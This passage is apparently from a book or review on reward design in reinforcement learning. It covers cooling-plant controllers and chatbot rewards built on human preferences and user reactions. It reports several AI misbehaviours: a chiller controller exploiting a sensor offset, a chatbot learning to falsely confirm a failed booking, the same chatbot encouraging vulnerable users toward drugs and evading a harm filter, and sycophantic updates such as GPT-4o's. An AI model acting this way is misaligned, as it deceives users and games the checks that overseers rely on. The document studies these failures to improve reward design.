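The two energy terms depend on the fan speed $f_m$ and the valve opening $o_m$ of unit $m$. Fan power grows with the cube of the speed, so slowing every fan by 10% reduces the fan term by 27%. Opening a valve wider lets in more cold water, which somewhat raises energy use elsewhere in the plant. The other two terms penalise heat. $T_n$ is the temperature at sensor $n$ in the aisle that supplies cold air to the servers, $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit $m$, and the two $\rho$ values are the limits. The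 $\beta$ values are weights, and $r_0$ is a constant that keeps the reward positive.

The logarithm makes each penalty rise gradually, starting before the air reaches the limit. For one sensor, before weighting, the penalty is 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 at three degrees above. Beyond that, it grows by about one per degree. The penalty never becomes a hard constraint, so if the reward gained from saving energy with slower fans exceeded the weighted penalty, the total reward would be higher with a hot aisle.

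With these weights, the system saved 14% to 21% of cooling energy over 2,000 hours of experiments in the data centre, without breaking a safety or operating limit. The researchers ran their full comparison with other methods in a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, because breaking a limit is unacceptable at a commercial site.

Zhan and colleagues assume that the cooling system can't affect the servers' power use. This assumption fails in the PUE example, where warmer air makes the server fans speed up. The temperature limit should keep the error small, but the reward would not reflect it.

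### Ranking the limits

A designer can make a system less likely to trade safety for energy savings by ranking the limits instead of adding their penalties together. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) applies this method to four chillers that serve nine buildings at an Australian university. At each step, the reward function checks the limits in order of seriousness. If the chosen settings break any of them, the system receives only the penalty for the most serious breach. It can earn a positive reward, which depends on power use, only if it meets all the hard limits. These require the chillers to supply as much cooling as the buildings need and the returning water to stay between about 6.6°C and 14°C.

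Suppose the penalty for water outside this range is 50 and the reward for low power use is at most 1. In an ordinary weighted sum, a big power saving might make up for a slight breach in the same step. The ranking prevents this by switching off the power reward during a breach. The size of the penalty still matters, because the return adds up rewards over many steps, and a policy could increase its return by breaching the range once if that gained more than 50 later.

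Over a two-month evaluation, the learned controller used 66.5 MWh, 28% less than the 92.4 MWh used under the existing rules. Average chiller efficiency rose from 8.03 to 8.81 units of cooling per unit of electricity, which by itself would save only about 9%. Most of the rest must have come from supplying less cooling, and Musgrave and colleagues credit part of the saving to a closer match between supply and demand.

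If the old rules were overcooling the buildings, this is a real gain. But the calculation assumes that pipes lose no cooling on the way to the buildings, and a real plant has to make up for those losses. The learned controller's power figures also appear to come from curves fitted to past data rather than a live trial, so nobody has yet tested whether the buildings would have stayed cool.

Musgrave and colleagues treated other limits as soft and gave them weights, including one that no chiller should run below 20% of its capacity. The learned controller broke this limit more often than the old rules, for short periods when the buildings needed less than 300 kW of cooling. That is below the 340 kW minimum for each of the three large chillers, but the small one could have supplied 142 kW or more without breaking the limit. The researchers also name the hand-made ranking as a weakness, because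 experts would have to produce a new one for each plant.

### When a breach ends the bill

Chervonyi and colleagues end the simulated episode when the system breaks a hard limit, and put softer limits into the reward. Ending the episode imitates a real plant, where operators take control away from a system that misbehaves. This discourages violations only if the system would have earned more reward by continuing.

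Suppose an episode lasts ten steps but ends early if the plant breaches a limit. The plant needs 500 kW to stay within its limits, and the reward at each step is minus the power used in kW. A system that stays within the limits throughout gets a return of −5,000. One that switches everything off at the first step uses no power, lets the water get too warm, and ends the episode with a return of 0. One that runs normally for one step and then causes a breach gets −500. Training would therefore teach the system to breach a limit as soon as possible, just as a robot penalised for every step learns to fall over when falling ends the episode.

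Chervonyi and colleagues use a reward that is always positive:

$$r=\frac{1}{W/\alpha+1}$$

$W$ is the power used, and α is about 1,000 kW for industrial chillers. At 500 kW, each step earns 0.67, so ten steps earn 6.7. Switching off at the first step earns only 1, because it forfeits the later rewards. On the tenth step there are no later rewards to lose, so switching off is better, earning 1 instead of 0.67. A designer can remove this incentive by giving no reward for the step on which the breach occurs.

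The formula also gives unequal rewards for equal savings in power. Two steps at 500 kW earn 1.33 in total, while one step at 0 kW followed by one at 1,200 kW earns 1.45 despite using 20% more energy. The reward therefore favours switching the plant off and then running it hard, unless the temperature limits rule that out.

Subtracting the power from a constant avoids this. With a constant of 2,000, the steady plant earns 1,500 + 1,500 = 3,000 and the uneven one earns 2,000 + 800 = 2,800. The $r_0$ in Zhan and colleagues' reward is a constant of this kind. If episodes never end early, such a constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

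### The Trane trials: choosing among 100,000 combinations

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the cooling company Trane, used filtering in two live trials at cooling plants for commercial buildings. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They adapted the method from Google's work on its own data centres, where cooling demand is steadier. The new sites also had several chillers to coordinate, which meant more settings and limits.

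The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over five minutes. Every five minutes, the software took in 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. To choose them, it first generated up to 100,000 combinations that respected the limits on the settings.

Ten neural networks then predicted what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes. They estimated the plant's average power and 24 quantities that had limits, such as the highest water temperature. The networks had the same design but started from different random values, so their predictions tended to differ most for combinations unlike those in the data. The software used the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

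The filter was deliberately conservative: it added one standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average and discarded the combination if the result was over the limit. For example, if the limit on water temperature is 45°F, a combination with an average prediction of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F passes, at 44.7°F. One with an average of 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.8°F fails, at 45.4°F, although it would probably have stayed within the limit.

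This margin is moderate. If the spread measured the uncertainty accurately and the errors followed a bell curve, a combination that only just passed would still break the limit about one time in six.

From the remaining combinations, the software usually chose the one with the lowest predicted power, again adding the standard deviation as a precaution. In 5% of decisions it subtracted the standard deviation instead, which favoured promising but uncertain combinations. This produced new data for the networks, which the team retrained every day. The filter applied to these decisions too.

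The team averaged power over a fixed period without discounting, partly because building managers find a fixed period easier to understand. But a 15-minute period is too short for deciding how many chillers to run, since a chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the team wrote rules by hand for that decision. The trials therefore tested a mixture of learned and hand-written control.

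Filtering depends on accurate predictions, but the first networks could have a low average error and still be useless for choosing settings. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so a network could predict energy use well from the weather and the load, without using the settings.

The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They then gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from periods of learned control, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

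### Limits that nobody had written down

The software had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on sensor readings. The managers could accept small breaches of the sensor limits, so penalties would have suited those limits, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get penalty values from the managers.

The difficulty is understandable, because running a building had never required a manager to say how many kilowatt-hours saved would justify water that was one degree too warm for ten minutes. The limits could not be made absolute either, because nobody can guarantee a future temperature. The filter avoids both problems because it needs the limit but not the amount of energy that would justify exceeding it.

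Even the limits were hard to obtain, because a manager could judge whether a given situation was acceptable but could not list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some limits were also complicated. The maximum for one water temperature depended on six other values, some read from sensors and others chosen by the manager, and any of them could change over time.

Before the trials began, the researchers drew up a long list of limits with Trane and the managers, but some turned out to be too tight. Sometimes the limits conflicted and the filter removed every combination, so control went back to the old program until somebody switched the learned system on again. In other cases, the limits ruled out actions that the old controller was taking and that the learned system would also have taken. Trane and the researchers worked through these cases and relaxed the limits.

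These errors were visible because they stopped the system or made it perform worse than the old rules. A missing limit can be harder to notice, because the only visible effect may be that the system saves more energy. The building control program ran its own safety checks on each action, and both Trane and the researchers could switch the learned system off.

A limit on a sensor reading also depends on the sensor's accuracy. At one site, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, which the team used to check the 45°F limit on water temperature. The system learned to give the chiller a setpoint of 47°F so that the main sensor would show 45°F. This saved energy and stayed within the limit as written. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the system could have learned to send out water that was too warm.

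### What the trials measured

Each trial lasted three months, with the learned system and Trane's rule-based controller running the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each switch between controllers and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned system used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

The team had tuned the old controllers before the trials, so savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. But the tests ran in the season between hot and cool weather, and the average over a full year could differ. The system saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high, because machines near full capacity leave the system few choices. Savings also grew during the trial, but the cause is uncertain because the team was collecting data and fixing software while it ran.

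The learned system stayed within the sensor limits about as often as the old controller, and both sometimes broke them. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the occupants were equally comfortable. That inference is reasonable if the limits capture comfort, but asking the occupants would be a stronger test.

The reward covered only the chiller plant. It did not count the water that evaporates in the cooling towers, or any extra electricity that fans elsewhere in the buildings may have used because of warmer water.

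### Google's data centres, and an argument over the name

The method used in these trials began with a system that recommended settings. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that Google trained on past sensor data to predict a data centre's future PUE. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would keep the data centre within its operating limits.

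In a live test, the system reduced cooling energy by 40%. Evans and Gao say this cut the PUE overhead, presumably the part of PUE above 1, by 15%. A PUE of 1.20, for example, would have fallen to 1.17, reducing the building's total energy use by 2.5%. On the typical day they present, PUE fell when the recommendations were turned on and rose when they were turned off. This is fairly direct evidence of an effect, but it does not show how large the saving would be over a year.

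Operators told Google that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. The next version therefore controlled the cooling directly, as Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, it chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy consumption from those that met the safety limits.

The software discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against the operators' list of limits. The local control system then made its own check, and operators could take over at any time. Google also kept the system within a narrower range than the plant could safely use, accepting smaller savings.

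Over nine months, the improvement grew from 12% to around 30%. Google measured it as energy per unit of cooling against a historical baseline, which is a weaker comparison than the alternating days of the Trane trials. This measure also doesn't count savings from needing less cooling. For example, a plant that supplies 100 units of cooling at 0.8 kW each uses 80 kW, while one that oversupplies the building with 130 units at 0.7 kW each uses 91 kW but scores better.

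Writers disagree about whether Google's systems count as reinforcement learning. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) says the 2018 algorithm used it and compares the approach to AlphaGo. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) counts the Trane trials as reinforcement learning, but not Google's data centres unless a public first-hand source shows that the controller was more than a predictive one. A predictive controller uses a model of the plant to forecast the results of different settings, then picks the best setting.

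The distinction is small here, because the Trane system also makes forecasts and chooses actions. Luo and colleagues count it as reinforcement learning because it learns from the results of its own choices and changes its behaviour every day. They also describe its core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, and cite the 2018 system. Their paper is good evidence for counting the 2018 system as reinforcement learning, although it appeared four years later and gives few details of that system. The case for the 2016 system is weaker, because it made predictions and people carried out the actions.

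Whether the method is called reinforcement learning makes little difference to reward design, because someone had to choose a quantity to minimise and a set of limits either way. The name does matter to anyone who cites Google's savings as evidence for reinforcement learning in particular.

### Meta's fans

Meta's method is less in doubt. Since 2021, the company has used reinforcement learning to control airflow in a pilot at one of its data centre regions. Most of Meta's data centres cool their servers with outside air, adding a mist of water when the air is too hot or too dry. The operating range is wide, from 65°F to 85°F (18°C to 30°C) and from 13% to 80% relative humidity.

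The learned system chooses only how much air to supply. This setting largely determines how much energy the supply fans use and how much water is needed to treat the air. Too little airflow lets hot air leak back to the front of the servers, so Meta also limits the temperature rise there or requires enough pressure to keep the hot air out.

Meta trained the policy in a simulator based on the physics of the building. Starting from real past conditions, Meta tried different airflows in the simulator and used those with the best reward as examples for the policy to learn from. The simulator could also include conditions that had not yet occurred in the data centre, such as near-breaches of limits, which past records rarely contain.

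On average, the pilot reduced supply-fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%, and Meta reports that temperatures never went outside the permitted range. Fan power grows roughly with the cube of fan speed, so reducing airflow by about 7% is enough to save 20% of the energy. The reported saving covers only the supply fans and excludes any extra energy used by the fans inside the servers. Meta compared the pilot's airflow with what the original controller would have set, which is a less direct comparison than running the two controllers on alternate days.

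Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres when it published these results. Its 20% is a share of fan energy, while the 14% to 21% that Zhan and colleagues report is a share of cooling energy, so the figures are not comparable. If cooling took 35% of a site's electricity, their result would be 5% to 7% of the total.

Few results come from live data centres. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has lagged behind the algorithms. It also finds that studies of forecasting for data centres rarely calculate how much energy a better forecast would save.

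## Dialogue: rewards learned from people's judgements and reactions

Designers of dialogue systems can't directly measure how good a conversation is, so they get most of their rewards from people, by asking them to judge answers or by recording how they react. The exception is conversations meant to accomplish a specific task, and the earliest dialogue rewards were written for those.

### Booking systems: success, less a charge per turn

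Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a telephone system that helped callers choose among about 150 restaurants in Cambridge, England. The reward for a whole call was

$$R = 20\times\text{success}-N$$

Here success is 1 if the caller got what they wanted and 0 if not, and $N$ is the number of turns. A six-turn call earns 14 if it succeeds and −6 if it fails.

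With these two numbers, one more question lowers the total reward by 1, so it is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 1/20, or 5 percentage points. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe what happens when the two are badly balanced. If the reward for success is too large, the system has little reason to avoid irritating habits such as repeating itself. If it is too small, the system offers a restaurant before finding out what the caller wants.

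Ultes and colleagues looked for better values in six simulated services. For a laptop shop, where customers could specify up to 11 features, they raised the reward for success from 20 to 47. An extra question was then worth asking if it raised the chance of success by about 2 percentage points. Success rose from 44.6% to 54.6%, and the average conversation grew from 7.5 turns to 8.7. For Cambridge restaurants, with only three features to specify, their method lowered the reward to 14. Success fell from 88.8% to 86.2%, and conversations were barely shorter, which they attributed to a fault in how they selected the weights. As with walking robots, a good balance for one task may not suit another.

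This kind of reward has remained in use. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018) combines a reward for success with a penalty for each turn. *An Asynchronous Updating Reinforcement Learning Framework for Task-oriented Dialog System* (2023) does the same and adds penalties for errors such as asking the user to confirm a detail they never gave.

It is hard to tell whether a call succeeded. When researchers pay people to test a system, they assign tasks, so software can check the result. In an example from Su and colleagues, the tester had to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address, but forgot to ask for the address and left satisfied. The software recorded a failure, while the tester reported a success. With real callers, the software has no record of the caller's goal, and many callers won't stay on the line to rate the call. Su and colleagues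 therefore trained a second model to estimate success from the record of the call, and the system asked the caller only when the estimate was uncertain.

Another approach needs no information about what the caller wants. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (2020) trains a model on experts' ratings of how well conversations with a bus information service went. Using the model's scores as the reward produced good results in five other services.

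Both methods replace a rule with a model of somebody's judgement. There is no alternative in open conversation, because when a person wants help with a wedding speech or wants to talk after a bad day, software can't judge success by looking up a booking afterwards.

### From pairs of answers to a score

The standard reward model learns from comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. A neural network gives each answer a score $r$, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a predicted choice:

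$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.223), or about 82%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the answer the person chose. This penalty is 0.20 if the person picked A and 1.70 if they picked B. After many thousands of comparisons, the network can score answers that nobody has rated.

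The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A scored 102 and B 100.5, the prediction would still be 82%. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning on its own, and scores for different prompts may not be comparable.

### A penalty for drifting

The designers now train the dialogue model to write answers with high scores. If they did nothing else, the policy could wander off to strange text that nobody had compared, where a high score may simply be an error. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), write the objective as

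$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty smaller, so the reward has more influence on training.

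This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a gushing one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1.

| $\beta$ | Weight of plain answer | Weight of gushing answer | Share of gushing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
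| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.01 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 14.8 | 94% |

The penalty slows the change but doesn't affect its direction, so if people's comparisons favour gushing, the policy will gush more at any positive $\beta$. In practice, training only approximates this solution.

### Hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a study of the Meta AI chatbot. It argues for using users' reactions instead of paid raters' judgements, because raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote and may not want what ordinary users want. Users can hold a finger on a message to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages.

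Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly because they correlated with users staying active. New users whose share of first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. This is a correlation, and people who like chatbots may give more hearts.

The team trained a model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. Because hearts are rare, the team raised the share of examples with a heart to 10%. The other examples are hard to interpret because most people who leave no heart have not reacted at all, which is weak evidence of whether they liked the message.

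The model worked well as a forecast, but the ten earlier versions of the chatbot it was tested on had not been trained to win hearts. Across those versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version received in live tests.

The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot, each with a different weight on hearts in its reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

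| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A gain of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version runs from roughly 1% to 19%, so its true gain could be very small. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many.

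Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%, but percentages are a poor way to express them because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. The baseline and the aggressive version differ by 0.25, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the better of two answers that far apart about 56% of the time.

The aggressive version also began to say goodbye too often. One user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time. The researchers quote "Bye! Sending Love!" as a typical phrase. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation that went well, rather than for the farewell itself. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

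Apart from the farewells, the chatbot's answers mostly became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks and warmer language, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style.

### How a weight can reverse a choice

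The weight on hearts could change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, one reply answers a question fully, while another answers it briefly and adds a warm farewell. Each gets marks from 0 to 1, and the total uses the study's weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Hearts | Total, hearts at 0.1 | Total, hearts at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
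| Full answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Brief answer and farewell | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

The full answer scores 0.14 higher on helpfulness and the farewell scores 0.7 higher on hearts, so the farewell gets the higher total reward once the weight on hearts exceeds 0.2. Below that weight, the designer would see no sign that the ranking was about to change.

Han and colleagues gave each of the three rewards its own set of prompts instead of adding up the scores for each answer. The weights set how much each reward counted in training overall. Answers to the hearts prompts were therefore judged only on hearts, so a pointless farewell was not penalised for being unhelpful. They suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which would make helpfulness a constraint, like a temperature limit in a data centre. They left that for later work and controlled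 the farewells by choosing a lower weight for hearts.

### Engagement as the goal

Another Meta team made engagement its stated aim. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model launched publicly in July 2024, and eight versions followed.

The team measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in a test in which a user engaged with the product at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions improved on the one before, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

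The team could not use either figure to score a single reply, so it needed a proxy for training. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and the team trained a Bradley–Terry model on their choices. Guessing would match the annotators on 50% of pairs. The model's last version matched them on 74.6% of pairs from recorded conversations, but on only 65% of pairs from conversations the annotators held themselves.

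The team checked each new version before release by calculating a win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's. For successful versions it was usually between 50% and 65%. For version 12, which failed, it was 70.7% on conversations from users but 43.7% on internal conversations, which came from staff and contractors. In the live test, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, which had learned from user conversations.

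They then decided that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, because a larger apparent improvement is more likely to be an error. Engagement rose again in versions 13 to 15. The limit is a sensible precaution, but it is based on a single failure, and the disagreement between the two kinds of conversation was at least as clear a warning.

Emoji use also jumped in versions 11 and 12, but version 11 had been one of the most successful, with an 18.2% gain in depth, so emojis alone may not explain the failure. A later experiment showed that the reward was not the only cause of the emoji use. The team removed emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that they could not affect the reward. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

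### Four faults in users' signals

The team also trained models to predict what users would do next, such as continuing the chat or giving a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues decided that these signals were unfit for direct training, for four reasons:

- People skip the thumbs-up when the system asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. The models therefore favour long answers over useful questions.
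- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, among thanks and good wishes, which favours flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses, for example between romantic role-play and making images. A model can score well by recognising the topic and ignoring the quality of the reply.
- A user who was already happy is more likely to approve of the next reply, so the models give too much weight to the mood of earlier messages.

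Rewarding endings is the same fault that produced Meta AI's farewells. Nie and colleagues still used two of the signals, continuing the chat and thumbs-up, but only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies when selecting examples for the model to imitate. The heart study used a similar method, in which Han and colleagues generated four answers to each prompt and trained on the best one. In CharacterFlywheel, though, the annotators' preferences remained the main score.

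### Is engagement what users want?

Nie and colleagues at Meta justify this goal by pointing out that most AI companies have aimed for knowledgeable assistants, while millions of people use products such as Character.ai and Replika for company and entertainment. For those users, even an accurate reply is bad if it ends a conversation they were enjoying. The model also improved in ways that users probably did want. The share of tested replies that broke character instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and needless refusals in users' own conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. The model did worse elsewhere, scoring 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test by version 7, compared with 68% for the general-purpose model of the same size.

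But the two measures cannot distinguish a person who returns because the conversations are good from one who returns because they are lonely and find it hard to stop. Depth can also rise when a user leaves. If one user sends 10 messages and another sends 50, the average is 30, but it rises to 50 if the first user gives up on the product. Breadth would fall in this case, so it is worth reporting both. A week is also too short to show whether a habit is good for someone.

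Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that companies like user feedback because it costs nothing and satisfied users come back. But they object that people often approve of an answer before its harm appears, cannot see everything the system did, and like to hear that they are right. Training a system on approval therefore rewards it for exploiting these weaknesses.

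### When the booking fails

They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained for safety. A language model played the users and marked conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Llama learned from the marked conversations over several rounds.

In one test, the system tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when told about an error, so the system learned to say that the booking had gone through. The older booking systems could have learned the same thing if they had relied on callers' ratings, since a caller given a false confirmation would report a success.

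In another test, users described a temptation such as drug use. Most rated sensible advice highly, but 2% approved only if the system encouraged them to give in. The trained model gave good advice to the majority and encouraged the vulnerable minority, whom it identified from background information about each user. An average over all users would hardly show the problem. The training did not change the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

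Two obvious fixes worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This had little effect on the harmful advice but improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking test, this stopped the false confirmations, but the system learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough, and the second model did not flag this as harmful.

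No real person took part, and the researchers decided how the vulnerable users would react. The experiments show what training can do when such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues argue that very few would be enough. The 2% result seems to support this, although vulnerability may be harder to recognise in real users' messages than in the experiments' prompts.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

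In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT with several rewards at once, based on factors such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

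Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their reports against the test results and decided to release the update.

The A/B test was weak evidence here because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to win approval tends to do well on a test of approval, just as the office robot would pass a test that used its own faulty reward.

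The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B test results are good. In its account, OpenAI gives no measurements and describes its findings as an early assessment. The thumbs-up reward was one of several changes in the update, and OpenAI published no test of the update without it.

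### Why preference training can increase sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues explain how sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, could arise even with a reward model that copies people's preferences perfectly. They also ask when training on a reward makes sycophancy more common.

Suppose the plain answer in the earlier table corrects a user's mistake and the gushing one agrees with it. Before training, the model agrees 10% of the time. If the score learned from raters' choices is one point higher for the agreeing answer, training raises that rate to 23% at $\beta = 1$ and 69% at $\beta = 3$. If the correction scores higher, the same training makes agreement rarer.

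When there are many possible agreeing answers and corrections, training increases sycophancy if the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher among the agreeing answers than among the corrections. Under light training, this amounts to comparing the two average scores. Under heavy training, a few answers with extreme scores can dominate. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 10% are charming enough to score 4. Agreeing answers score −0.5 on average, so light training reduces sycophancy. But at $\beta = 1$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is about 5.8 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections, so sycophancy increases.

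The effect also depends on the starting model, and is largest when that model was already about as likely to agree with a mistake as not. If the model agrees with a particular mistake only once in a thousand answers, the same one-point advantage at $\beta = 1$ raises this to less than three in a thousand.

The scores come from people's choices between an answer that agrees with a mistake in the prompt and one that corrects it. A rater may choose agreement because it is kinder, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias toward agreement is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. If so, it is a particular problem for thumbs-up buttons, because the person rating the answer always wrote the prompt.

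To find out how common the bias is, the researchers took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. This directly supports the theory, although the agreeing and correcting answers were written by a model instructed to agree or correct, and may differ from those it would give without that instruction.

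Their remedy is to subtract a charge for agreement when the user's belief is false:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=r-\lambda A$$

$A$ is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that the right $\lambda$ keeps agreement at or below its starting rate while changing the trained policy as little as possible. In the example with a one-point advantage, $\lambda$ is 1 and the model still agrees 10% of the time, so the correction prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what was already there.

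Computing $A$ during training also requires software to detect whether the user holds a belief, whether that belief is false, and whether the answer endorses it. This is hard because people often only imply their beliefs, and an answer can endorse a belief by leaving something out. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses, much as the booking system bypassed its filter. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several answers. They have not trained a model with their own correction, so its effect on the model's other abilities is unknown.

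### Goblins

A reward can also affect conversations where the designers never applied it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to put goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", was meant to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins were mentioned about 78 times as often per Nerdy response as per other response.

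OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for nerdy style. Staff compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures, and in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, this reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned them. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, but playful metaphors about small creatures presumably resembled the style the designers wanted, and training made such metaphors more common.

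The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. All the personalities use the same network, so a change that makes a phrase more likely in one can make it more likely in the others. OpenAI also says it reuses some of the model's answers as examples for further training, so the next model learns to imitate any goblins in them. The examples used for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and a search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

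A spread like this is hard to catch by checking the reward on the conversations it was written for, because one goblin there is harmless and may even please a user of the Nerdy personality. The problem appeared in the total number of goblins across conversations with people who had not asked for them.

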